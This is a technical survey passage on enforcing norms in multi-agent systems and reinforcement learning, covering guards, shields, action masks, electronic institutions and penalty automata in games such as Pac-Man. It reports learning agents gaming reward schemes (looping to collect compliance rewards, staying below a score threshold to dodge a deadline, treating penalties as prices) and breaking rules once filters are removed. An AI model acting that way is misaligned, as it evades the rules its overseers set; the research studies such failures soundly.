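*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) proves that some norms cannot be regimented, however much control and computing power the designer has. The paper studies *guards*, functions that take the events so far and return the states that may come next, so a guard can block a step after some series of events and allow it after others. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it allows exactly those courses of events that comply with the norm.

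A guard that blocks only violations cannot enforce an obligation without a deadline. Suppose a library's only rule is that borrowers must eventually return each book. A borrower who keeps a book on the first day has broken no rule, because they could return it the next day. The same is true every day after that, so the guard never has a reason to intervene, even if the borrower breaks the rule by keeping the book forever. Looking further ahead does not help, because the borrower could always return the book later.

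The guard could enforce the rule by demanding the book at once, but this would also stop a borrower who planned to return it next week, as the rule allows. Alechina and colleagues show that guards can enforce obligations of this kind, but in general only by also blocking some lawful behaviour.

Inspectors could not enforce the rule either, because they could not show on any particular day that the borrower had broken it. The remedy is to add a deadline to the norm. Once the rule allows two weeks, an inspector can detect a violation if the borrower still has the book on the fifteenth day, and a guard in a simulated library could prevent that violation.

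Norms that prohibit a state are easier to enforce. A guard can enforce them perfectly if some lawful course of events exists and the guard looks far enough ahead. One of the paper's examples works like a delivery robot at a junction between two corridors, and the robot can neither stop nor turn round in either corridor. The left corridor leads to a private ward after three steps, and the right one leads to a storeroom where the robot can stay. The norm prohibits the robot from ever entering the ward.

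A guard that looks three steps ahead detects the danger and sends the robot right. A guard that looks only two steps ahead allows both corridors. If the robot goes left, this guard detects the ward one step later, when every possible move leads there. It can then only block every move, which Alechina and colleagues call a deadlock. For a norm like this one, the guard may have to look as many steps ahead as the system has states.

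A designer can avoid the long lookahead by computing in advance, as for a shield, which states make a violation unavoidable. The guard then has to check only the next state. This computation is quick for simple prohibitions. For norms in general, all known methods can take exponential time even to check whether a given guard enforces a given norm.

### Norms that an agent cannot follow

The robot at the junction could comply by choosing the right corridor, but sometimes an agent has no compliant choice. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot in a care home. The patient's family requires it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the doctor requires it to hold a device as soon as asked. If the family enters just as the doctor makes the request, the robot must break one of the rules because it can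 perform only one action at a time.

The robot could switch itself off. Some definitions would count this as compliance because they cover an agent's behaviour only up to the point where it stops. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this weak compliance and consider it inadequate here, since a robot that stands still has neither left the room nor held the device. Their stricter definition requires an endless sequence of compliant steps, so the agent cannot comply by stopping.

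They prove that an agent meets this definition exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. Conflicts can arise in three ways. A norm may require an action that the agent cannot perform, for example if the robot has no arm to hold the device. One norm may require an action that another prohibits. Or, as in the care home, two norms may require different actions at the same moment.

Every agent can provably comply with norms that only prohibit actions, provided that it can always wait and no norm prohibits waiting. The proof does not extend to norms about outcomes, which an agent can break by doing nothing.

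Obligations are safe under two further conditions. The agent must be able to perform the required action whenever the obligation applies, and no two obligations may apply at once. The care home could meet the second condition by requiring the robot to leave when the family enters, unless the doctor has just asked for help.

If the care home leaves the rules as they are, neither a filter nor sanctions will give it full compliance. A filter would block every action, as it did for the parent who had promised to come to dinner. With sanctions, the robot could choose the smaller one, but it would still incur at least one, however large the care home made them.

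### Electronic institutions

Some designers have built whole systems around regimentation. One kind is the *electronic institution*, a software environment in which agents from different owners interact under explicit rules. Designers specify these institutions in the ISLANDER language and run them on the AMELI platform. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give the electronic auction house Fishmarket as an example.

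In ISLANDER, agents act only by sending messages. The designer divides the institution into scenes, such as an auction round, and gives each scene a protocol. The protocol is a diagram of the conversation's possible states, with arrows for the messages that lead from one state to the next. A message is prohibited if the diagram has no arrow for it in the current state. An agent's role, such as buyer or seller, determines which scenes it can enter.

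In AMELI, agents never contact the institution directly. Each agent has a *governor*, a program that relays its messages and discards those the protocol does not allow. If a buyer sends a bid after the round has closed, the governor discards it. This gives the institution the full control that prevention requires, even though it has no access to the agents' programs.

Governors also keep a list of each agent's obligations. When a buyer wins an auction, the governor records that the buyer has to pay, and it removes the entry once the buyer pays. A governor can block a message but cannot make an agent send one, so it can regiment the prohibition on late bids but not the obligation to pay. A designer who wants buyers to pay has to give them a reason, such as the threat of a sanction, but according to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, ISLANDER had no way to specify sanctions. It also could not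 control actions outside the conversation, such as delivering the fish.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such systems. Dastani and colleagues wrote in 2008 that ISLANDER and AMELI rely on regimentation alone. *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 review by Yan, Nardin and colleagues, lists electronic institutions as both regimenting and enforcing norms. Part of the disagreement may be about whether tracking an agent's obligations counts as enforcement.

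The review classifies eleven frameworks by who manages the rules. Eight leave this to the organisation, the part of the system that sets up roles and coordinates the agents. All eight can enforce rules, and five can also regiment them. In two other frameworks, the agents manage the rules themselves, for example by monitoring and sanctioning one another, and only one framework combines the two approaches. Yan and colleagues find this surprising, because a self-regulating system needs agents that can manage rules. Many researchers have designed agents that take norms into account, but most build obedience into the agent, so they don't have to decide how to respond to violations.

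The review also finds that few frameworks have good ways to change rules while the system is running. Most organisation-centred frameworks offer some way to do this, but it is often basic. Either the designer writes conditions in advance that switch rules on and off, or the whole organisation has to be restructured. Yan and colleagues have not yet compared the benefits and limits of the different designs, so the review shows what researchers have built but not which design works best.

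### When a hospital relaxes its rules

Hospitals need rules that change with circumstances. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) describes a hospital that requires doctors to log in to its servers before they can see patients' records or operate. After a public emergency nearby, several unconscious patients need surgery at once. The hospital has too few doctors of its own, doctors from elsewhere cannot log in, and the patients cannot consent.

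Kafalı and colleagues compared a strict set of rules, which never allows outside doctors to operate, with a relaxed set, which allows them to operate when conditions are not normal. They scored each set on *liveness* and *safety*. Liveness is the share of 48 possible surgical procedures that the hospital could carry out. Safety is the share of the procedures carried out that do not involve an outside doctor.

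| Situation | Strict rules: liveness | Strict rules: safety | Relaxed rules: liveness | Relaxed rules: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

On a normal day, the two sets of rules perform equally well. In the emergency, the strict rules allow 5 procedures and the relaxed rules allow 35, about 30 of which involve outside doctors. When the servers fail, nobody can log in, so the strict rules stop all surgery, while the relaxed rules still allow 10 procedures.

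Kafalı and colleagues produced these scores with a computer model and generated costs, not data from a real hospital. The safety score is also crude. It counts every operation by an outside doctor as unsafe, even if the patient recovers, while a hospital that treats nobody during a server failure gets a perfect score. The table shows how much surgery the strict rules prevent in the model, but not how many patients the relaxed rules would harm.

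The paper's own definition of safety is more useful to a designer. It requires that someone be held to account whenever something bad happens, so a hospital can let people in and still be safe if it can deal with violations afterwards. The hospital is accountable too, and it breaks a norm if the system locks out a doctor the hospital has authorised even though the patient has consented.

Access controls also cover only part of what the hospital wants to protect. They can restrict who opens a record, but not what a doctor tells a colleague about the patient. For those conversations, the hospital has to rely on doctors knowing they will be held accountable for a breach.

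That works only if the hospital can still reach the doctor later. Kafalı and colleagues consider a further relaxation that would also admit doctors from abroad. It would make more surgery possible, but they judge it less safe because the doctors' credentials might not be valid in the hospital's country and holding them accountable would be difficult.

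## What does an agent learn when prohibited actions are hidden from it?

A learning agent uses the results of actions it has tried to work out which ones are worth taking. If a filter stops it from ever trying a prohibited action, it gets no evidence that the action is bad and may take it as soon as the filter is gone.

### Two actions and four reports

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, shows how this happens. The agent keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. After each action it updates the entry for that action:

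q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, max q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves.

Suppose the office agent learns from scratch how to send reports with customer data. It can use the portal, which is slow and earns a reward of −2, or the public link, which breaks the rule and earns −20. Each task ends when the report is sent, so there is no next state. With α at 0.5, each update moves the chosen action's entry halfway to the reward. Both entries start at 0, and the agent picks the action with the higher value, or the portal if the two are equal.

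| Reports sent | With filter: portal | With filter: link | No filter: portal | No filter: link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 3 | −1.75 | 0 | −1.5 | −10 |
| 4 | −1.875 | 0 | −1.75 | −10 |

The unfiltered agent breaks the rule once, on the second report, and then goes back to the portal. The filtered agent never breaks it, but if the filter is switched off before the fifth report, that agent will choose the link, because the link's value of 0 is higher than the portal's −1.875. More training with the filter on would not help, because the portal's value would keep falling towards −2 while the link's stayed at 0.

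If the portal earned +2 instead, its value would rise above 0 and the agent would keep using it without the filter, but only because both entries started at 0. If the designer had started both at 5, the portal's value would have fallen towards 2 and the link would again have had the higher value. In both cases, the link keeps the value the designer gave it.

### Hidden actions in a neural network

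Most current learning agents use a neural network instead of a table. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each have a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. If a mask hides the third action, the update raises the first score by 0.67, lowers the second and fourth by 0.33 each, and leaves the third unchanged.

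If the agent applies this update in full, the scores become 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. Without the mask, it would now choose the third action with a probability of about 0.23, and the second and fourth with about 0.16 each. The hidden action is now more likely than two of the permitted ones, although the agent has never tried it.

A network can also apply what it learns in one state to others, which a table cannot. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One of these, descending to the next floor, works only on a staircase. Agents trained with a mask learned to descend when they could. In states where the mask hid the action, their networks still gave it a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, compared with about 0.02 for an untrained network. Because the mask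 always blocked the action where it was invalid, training did little to teach the networks to distinguish those states from the ones where it was valid.

Something similar could happen to the office agent if the company allows public links for brochures. The agent would learn from the brochures that links are quick and convenient. Because the filter would hide the link option whenever a document contained customer data, the agent wouldn't learn that those documents were different.

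### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when a mask is removed after training. Their agents played a small strategy game in which a worker collects resources and carries them back to a base. To give an order, the agent must first select the square where one of its units stands. On the largest map, usually only 2 of the 576 squares are valid, and the mask hid the rest.

The table gives the average reward per game at the end of training, over four runs. The last column is for agents that trained without a mask and received a penalty for each invalid action. It shows the best result from the four penalty sizes Huang and Ontañón tried, one of which was zero.

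| Map size | Mask kept | Mask removed | Best result with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

Huang and Ontañón stress that the agents could still do something useful without the mask, and on the three larger maps they did far better than any agent trained with penalties. But they had not learned to avoid the actions the mask had blocked. On the 16 × 16 map, they selected an invalid square about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Most of the agents trained with penalties made almost no such mistakes, though they also collected almost nothing on the larger maps.

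An invalid order in this game only wastes a turn, whereas a prohibited action usually takes effect, which is why it needs to be prohibited. An office agent that made mistakes at the same rate would be publishing customer data.

In the 2026 Craftax study, scores fell more sharply, from 45.6 with the correct mask to −0.9 without it. This drop is weaker evidence of dependence on the mask than its size suggests, because the test without the mask made agents rely on predictions of which actions were valid, and the agents that scored −0.9 had never been trained to make them. The result doesn't show how they would have played with all 43 actions open to them. The high probabilities they gave to descending in the wrong places are better evidence of dependence.

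As a possible remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues kept the mask during training but also trained the network to predict whether the mask would allow each action. The agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions instead of the mask, about the same as an agent trained without a mask (43.9). It scored 48.8 with the correct mask, so learning to predict the mask seems to have also improved its play. The method requires correct labels for every action during training, and it was tested only on games with discrete actions and symbolic observations.

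### Penalising the blocked choice

A simpler remedy is to keep blocking the action but penalize the agent for choosing it. In the two-route example, a penalty of −20 for choosing the blocked link would bring the link's value to −10 after one update, without any data leaving the company.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this in their 2022 experiments with the two-player game *Snake*. They call a shield *informed* if it sends the agent a penalty, here −100, for each action it blocks. One group of experiments used a reckless agent, whose rewards encouraged it to get dangerously close to its rival and win by cutting it off. After training, each version of the agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one with a risk limit of 0.01.

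| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, blocks only | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, blocks and penalises | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, blocks and penalises | 741 | 925 |

The agents performed about equally well with the shield on, however they had been trained, and none lost a game through a collision. When the shield was turned off, the agent trained without one was clearly the best. Adding penalties during training helped, but closed less than half of the gap between the agent trained with a strict shield that only blocked actions and the agent trained without a shield.

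The results for a more cautious agent, which concentrated on eating apples, were similar. Penalties from a strict shield greatly reduced its collisions in games without a shield, while penalties from a lenient one made little difference. In both cases, the agents trained without a shield were still safer.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty may be to blame. An unshielded snake gets its penalty when it crashes, whereas an informed shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent may find it harder to connect the penalty with the danger. Another reason is probably that the shield keeps the agent out of dangerous positions, so the agent never practises getting out of them. A penalty for moving towards such a position can't teach the agent how to escape it.

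They conclude that safety can be guaranteed only if a shield stays on while the agent is in use. This also holds for agents trained without a shield, since the best of them still won 43 more games with one.

### What the agent gains from a filter

The unshielded snakes had learned about collisions by colliding, over 270,000 training steps. That is acceptable in a computer game but would be a terrible way to train a real car. The shielded snakes avoided most of these collisions and earned more reward throughout training. In an experiment with a simpler learner, the shielded agent lost no training games to collisions. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield in place, compared with 54 for the agent trained without one.

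Filters also save the time an agent would spend on useless actions. Huang and Ontañón's masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of their training, whatever the map size, while the agents with penalties needed between 0.4% and 3.4%.

Zabounidis and colleagues identify a less obvious benefit. An agent without a mask tries to descend in many places that have no staircase, finds that it achieves nothing, and lowers the action's score. Because the network shares its parameters between states, the score also falls for staircases the agent has not yet reached. Under certain conditions, they prove that the probability of descending at the first staircase is at most

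e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the reductions so far. With 43 actions and K at 5, that is less than 1 in 6,000. In their experiments, the probability dropped below 1 in 10,000 within the first 50 million frames, and the agents took a long time to recover. A mask prevents this, because failed attempts never happen and so can't discourage the agent.

The same effect could occur in an agent that learns from punishment. If it is often punished for sending customer data by public link, it may stop using public links for brochures too. Filters can therefore leave an agent too ready to use public links, while penalties can leave it too reluctant.

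### Learning the limits from other shoppers

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the mask or the shield. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little had an agent work out its own limits by watching others in a simulated supermarket, which had norms against actions such as shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit.

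The agent first watches shoppers who follow the norms. If it always sees the same action in a given state, it records that action as obligatory there, and if it sees different actions, it records all of them as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden. It then learns the task by Q-learning, carrying out the obligatory action where there is one and otherwise choosing only among permitted actions.

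In the first test, the agent had to fetch a shopping basket from anywhere in the shop. It learned from 1,000 demonstrations and recorded an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had to act. That left it very little to learn, and it completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The agent also broke no norms, whereas an ordinary learner that practised the full shopping trip could break more than 50 in a single early attempt.

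The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the teacher that provided the demonstrations had already made mistakes while learning. The teacher was another Q-learner, which had trained for 2,500 attempts with a penalty of 50 for each violation. The method would reduce mistakes overall if people or existing agents could provide the demonstrations, or if many new agents could learn from one teacher.

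The method also assumes that the teachers never break a norm. If one of them shoplifted, the agent would record shoplifting as permitted, or as obligatory if it saw no other action in that state.

Even with perfect teachers, many of the recorded obligations are not norms. One requires the shopper to walk north from a particular square, which the teacher probably did because it was the quickest way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish an obligatory action from one that is merely the best. More demonstrations would loosen the limits by showing other routes. A second procedure compares complete shopping trips and looks for changes they have in common. From two trips, it concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put goods in it, pay and leave. These are closer to real norms, and the agent could cite them to explain its actions, for example by saying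 that it had to pay before leaving.

The third assumption is that every action has its intended effect. If another shopper pushed the agent onto a square that no teacher had visited, all its actions there would count as forbidden, and it would not know how to get back. Scheutz and Little suggest that the more general obligations might guide it, but they have not tested this. They also did not remove the limits after training, so their study doesn't show how much the agent depends on them.

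### When dependence on the filter matters

A chess program loses nothing by not knowing about illegal moves, because no opponent or tournament will accept one. The same is true for any filter that is a fixed part of the agent's world, such as banking software that can't record a balance below zero. Depending on a filter is harmless if it is there whenever the agent acts and covers everything the agent can do. For example, the shielded snake that did worst without its shield won 906 out of 1,000 games with it.

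Problems arise when the filter in use differs from the one in training. A robot may train in a simulator that identifies exactly which actions are valid, then work in a building where nobody can supply that information. The filter may also fail. If the program that recognises customer data misses a column, the office agent acts on its own preferences, and its training has given it no reason to avoid the link.

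New actions cause the same problem even when the filter works as designed. If the company installs a new file-sharing tool, a filter that lists prohibited tools won't include it, and an agent that never learned why the public link was blocked can't recognise that the new tool is similar. A filter built from past accidents, such as the table that Shperberg and colleagues use, is especially prone to this problem. It can't help a self-driving car the first time a dog runs in front of the car. A learned shield might generalise to unfamiliar dangers, but it might also block safe actions and allow some past mistakes to be repeated.

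Designers who have a simulator can measure how much an agent depends on its shield before that dependence causes problems. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and had the snakes play 1,000 games without the shield, in a setting where crashes were harmless.

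## How can a learning agent be taught norms that it is able to break?

An agent that is free to break norms during training can learn from penalties how serious each violation is. Much of the work on such agents comes from the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien). Researchers there started with a filter, then used its output to penalize the agent during training. They later replaced the filter with small automata that penalize the agent for each norm it breaks.

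Many of their experiments use the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. A ghost that catches Pac-Man normally ends the game. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. The researchers add a norm against eating ghosts, so the agent can score more by breaking the norm than by keeping it.

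### The normative supervisor

The normative supervisor runs after the agent observes the state and before it chooses an action. As Neufeld describes it, a program translates the current state into facts, such as "the blue ghost is scared" and "the blue ghost is in the cell to the north". It passes these facts and the norms, which are written in defeasible deontic logic, to a theorem prover, which works out what conclusions follow.

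The norms can be abstract, because the designer can add constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. In Neufeld's experiments, Pac-Man has a single duty, to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating the ghost. If a scared blue ghost is in the cell to the north, the prover derives from these norms that Pac-Man must not move north, and the supervisor removes that move. The agent then takes the remaining move it values most. If no move complies with the norms, the supervisor allows only the least bad one.

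The supervisor is still a filter, so all the reasoning about norms happens outside the agent, which doesn't consider norms when it evaluates its actions. This lets a designer change a norm without retraining the agent. The supervisor also needs only a description of the current state, not a model of how the environment behaves.

Without a model, however, the supervisor cannot look ahead as a shield does. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private property. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, and the car has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. If the road leading there is one-way, turning back is illegal too, and the supervisor can only pick the lesser violation.

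### Learning from the prover's verdict

Neufeld's solution, norm-guided reinforcement learning, uses the prover during training. The agent can take any action, but it receives a penalty if the prover concludes that the action was prohibited:

R_N(s, a) = p if the norms prohibit a in state s, and 0 otherwise,

where p is a negative number. The agent keeps this penalty separate from its ordinary reward, so it learns two values for each action. One predicts its future points in the game, and the other its future penalties.

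Neufeld tried two ways of choosing an action from these values. One adds them together, with a weight on the penalties. The other puts the norms first: the agent finds the actions with the best penalty value, then picks the one with the highest expected points.

When the norms take priority, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Changing p from −1 to −50 multiplies every penalty value by 50, which leaves the order of those values unchanged. The designer therefore never has to decide how many points a violation is worth, as they would when choosing the weight in a weighted sum.

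Neufeld tested both methods on a small version of the game, with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets on a 5-by-3 grid. The highest possible score without eating the ghost was 599. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000. The two norm-guided methods produced the same results, so they share a row here.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
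|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Under the supervisor, the ordinary agent ate no ghosts but played badly. Its strategy had probably depended on eating the ghost, and the supervisor blocked this without giving it another plan. Norm-guided training cut the number of ghosts eaten by five-sixths and barely lowered the score, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one in seven games.

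Most of those violations were avoidable. With the supervisor on, the same agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost just as it swallowed the power pellet. So a compliant move must have been available almost every time, but the agent had not learned to take it.

The agents responded to the content of the norms. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the norm-guided agents went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the ordinary agent.

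But the prover only answers yes or no, which is too little information when every option breaks a norm. Suppose the office agent ought to send its report through the portal and, failing that, through the mail gateway. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation. If the portal is down, the agent can choose between the gateway and the public link. Because it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to use the portal implies a prohibition on everything else, so the prover rejects both routes. The agent receives the same penalty for each and will pick the link because it is quicker. Counting the broken norms would distinguish the routes, because the gateway breaks one and the link breaks two.

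Conflicts between norms raise a similar problem. If one norm overrides another, an agent that obeys the stronger norm receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. It is less suitable when the agent's own choices led to the conflict, because the agent never learns to avoid such situations.

Norm-guided learning is also slow because the prover has to run every time the agent enters a new state in training. Neufeld and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it leaves out norms about time, such as deadlines.

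### Why rewarding compliance fails

Temporal logic handles deadlines well, and De Giacomo and others had already used it to train agents. They called their technique the restraining bolt, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each rule as a formula and attaches a reward, which the agent receives whenever its history so far satisfies the formula.

Rewarding an agent for compliance works poorly when a norm applies only under some condition. The agent complies with "If you are at a tree, do not cut it" wherever there is no tree, so it earns the reward at almost every step. It can then collect more reward by making the task last longer. Neufeld and colleagues found in experiments that this led agents to get stuck in cycles.

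They work through an example with a merchant who crosses a map to a market, collecting wood and ore on the way. Each resource earns the merchant 50 points when it extracts it and 100 when it unloads it at the market. A norm prohibits extracting wood, and the merchant earns r points for every step on which it complies. At the moment it is in an area full of bandits, and it has three options:

- It can fight its way out, take only ore and reach the market, collecting r ten times.
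- It can take both ore and wood, which gives up r once.
- It can stay where it is and keep trying to escape, which never succeeds, until it has suffered too much damage. It then loses 50 points but has collected r fifteen times.

A reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much. Wood earns 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, so obeying the norm is better than taking the wood only if

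r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1.

By a similar calculation, going to market is better than staying with the bandits only if r is below about 60, so no reward meets both conditions.

If the merchant instead earns nothing for complying and loses r points for taking wood, the penalty must still exceed 103.1 to make the wood unprofitable. But it no longer has an upper limit, because staying with the bandits now brings no reward, only the eventual loss of 50 points.

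Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the technique. A *normative restraining bolt* describes how a norm can be violated and deducts points when the agent violates it. The idea resembles Anderson's definition of obligation.

### One automaton for each norm

A normative restraining bolt turns each description of a violation into an automaton, which follows the agent's history and enters a final state when the violation is complete. The agent's reward for a step becomes

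R′ = R − Σ rᵢ,

where R is the ordinary reward and the sum adds the penalty rᵢ for every norm i whose automaton has just entered its final state.

One of the merchant's norms requires it, after it has been at home, to reach the market before sunset, with a penalty of 50. The automaton needs three states, which can be called idle, due and broken. Here is what happens if the merchant arrives late:

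| Situation | State of the automaton | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant is at home | Due | None |
| Merchant is on the road, sun is up | Due | None |
| Merchant is on the road, sun has set | Broken, then back to idle | −50 |
| Merchant is at the market, sun has set | Idle | None |

If the merchant had reached the market in daylight, the automaton would have moved from "due" to "idle" without a penalty. The agent observes both its surroundings and the automaton's state. Without the state, a merchant on the road at dusk couldn't tell whether it still had to visit the market or had already been there. In the experiment, the trained agent took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived on time.

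If the automaton stayed in its final state rather than returning to idle, it could not distinguish a second violation from the first, and an agent that had broken a norm once would lose nothing more by breaking it again. For a norm that requires the agent to maintain something until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state instead of to idle, because the agent can break such a norm repeatedly while it remains in force.

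Separate automata also avoid two problems with combining all the norms into one temporal-logic formula. First, if two norms conflict, no behaviour can satisfy the formula, so an agent trained to maximise its chance of satisfying it scores zero whatever it does and cannot learn which violation is worse. Second, a contrary-to-duty obligation adds nothing to a formula that already contains the corresponding duty, as with the office agent's rule about taking down a public link.

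If each norm has its own penalty, an agent that has broken one norm still has a reason to obey the next. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a norm against entering dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5, and a norm that it must hand over its goods if bandits attack it there, with a penalty of 120. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area because of the map's layout, and it gave up its goods there. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although it would have found more resources there.

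The researchers chose these penalties by trial and error, and the sizes don't show which norm matters more. A penalty of 5 is probably enough to keep the merchant out of dangerous areas because the merchant would also lose its goods there. The larger penalty has to outweigh the value of the goods.

A permission returns the points that the agent loses for breaking a norm. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for extracting wood but got them back if it was carrying no wood at the time. It extracted wood exactly once.

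### Pac-Man with neural networks

The merchant's world is small enough for a table of values. Each automaton multiplies the number of states the table must cover, so three norms with three-state automata make the table 27 times larger. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines normative restraining bolts with neural networks, which don't need a separate entry for each state.

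The Pac-Man agent plays in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, 2 power pellets and 2 ghosts, one blue and one orange. It earns 10 points for a food pellet, 200 for a ghost and 500 for winning, and loses a point for every step. The maximum score is 1,795, which requires eating both ghosts after each power pellet. An agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 995.

The study uses four norms in various combinations:

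- *Vegan* prohibits eating ghosts.
- A permission allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost after all. Together with the vegan norm, this makes it "vegetarian".
- *Hungry* requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- *Penalty* requires Pac-Man to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost.

The researchers used two standard learning methods, DQN and PPO. DQN estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, while PPO directly adjusts the probability of each action. For each set of norms, the table gives the results for the method the researchers had found worked better. Where there are no norms, it gives the results for DQN. Each figure is an average over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

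| Norms in force | Method | Prohibited ghosts eaten per game | Games with a missed "hungry" deadline | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | (3.71 ghosts, none prohibited) | (65%, no deadline in force) | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 5.6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% | 909 |
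| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agent ate about one ghost every 112 games, while an agent without norms ate nearly four per game. The vegan agent also won more often, though its score was lower because ghosts are worth many points.

Hungry and vegan contradict each other, so Pac-Man must break at least one of them in any game where it reaches 100 points. The researchers gave hungry priority, which makes eating exactly one ghost the best result. The PPO agents came close to this, eating more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6% of games, they both ate a ghost and missed the deadline. With the third norm added, they almost always stood still after eating, as the contrary-to-duty obligation required.

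The DQN agents did much worse with the same conflict. They won only 18% of their games, with an average score of 44. They missed the deadline in 41% of games but ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, so they broke neither norm in at least half of their games, which is possible only if they never reached 100 points in those games. The averages don't show whether they had learned to avoid the deadline or just played badly, but an agent could avoid the penalties by staying below 100 points. A deadline that depends on the agent's own progress gives it a reason not to make progress, much as a reward for compliance does.

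PPO agents had more difficulty learning permissions than prohibitions. Agents without norms ate the blue ghost about 1.8 times per game. Vegetarian agents were permitted to eat it too, and those trained with DQN did so 1.9 times, but those trained with PPO did so only 0.73 times. According to Neufeld and colleagues, this is probably because PPO agents were less able to distinguish the ghosts using the features they received.

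Those agents received 83 prepared features, such as the positions of the ghosts. Agents that learned from screen images followed the vegan norm even better, eating fewer than one ghost per 1,000 games. As vegetarians they ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, because scared ghosts turn pale and are hard to tell apart by colour. Training failed when the hungry and vegan norms applied together. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, so the agent struggles to connect it with the missed opportunity.

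Neufeld and colleagues compare their vegan agents with two other recent methods, which rely on a planner and an abstract model of the game. Agents using those methods ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game, against 0.005 for PPO with restraining bolts and 0.009 for DQN. Agents under the normative supervisor had eaten 0.02 and 0.04 per game in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. Learning may help because the agent can stay away from corridors where two scared ghosts could trap it, whereas the supervisor reacts only once the agent is there. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the agents with restraining bolts trained for more steps than the planner-based ones. None of these methods guarantees compliance the way a shield does. Even the best agent ate about one ghost every 200 games, in addition to those it ate while learning.

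The automata also need correct information about what is happening. In the game, a program detects without error when Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost. If a robot had to recognise such events from camera images, its mistakes would produce undeserved penalties and let real violations go unpunished.

### When a penalty becomes a price

The main objection to using penalties is that they teach the agent that taking wood lowers its total reward, but not that it must not take wood. A penalty of 150 is enough to deter the merchant at present, but if wood became twice as valuable, the penalty would have to exceed 206. An agent trained under the new prices with a penalty of 150 would take the wood and accept the penalty, and by its own calculation it would be doing nothing wrong.

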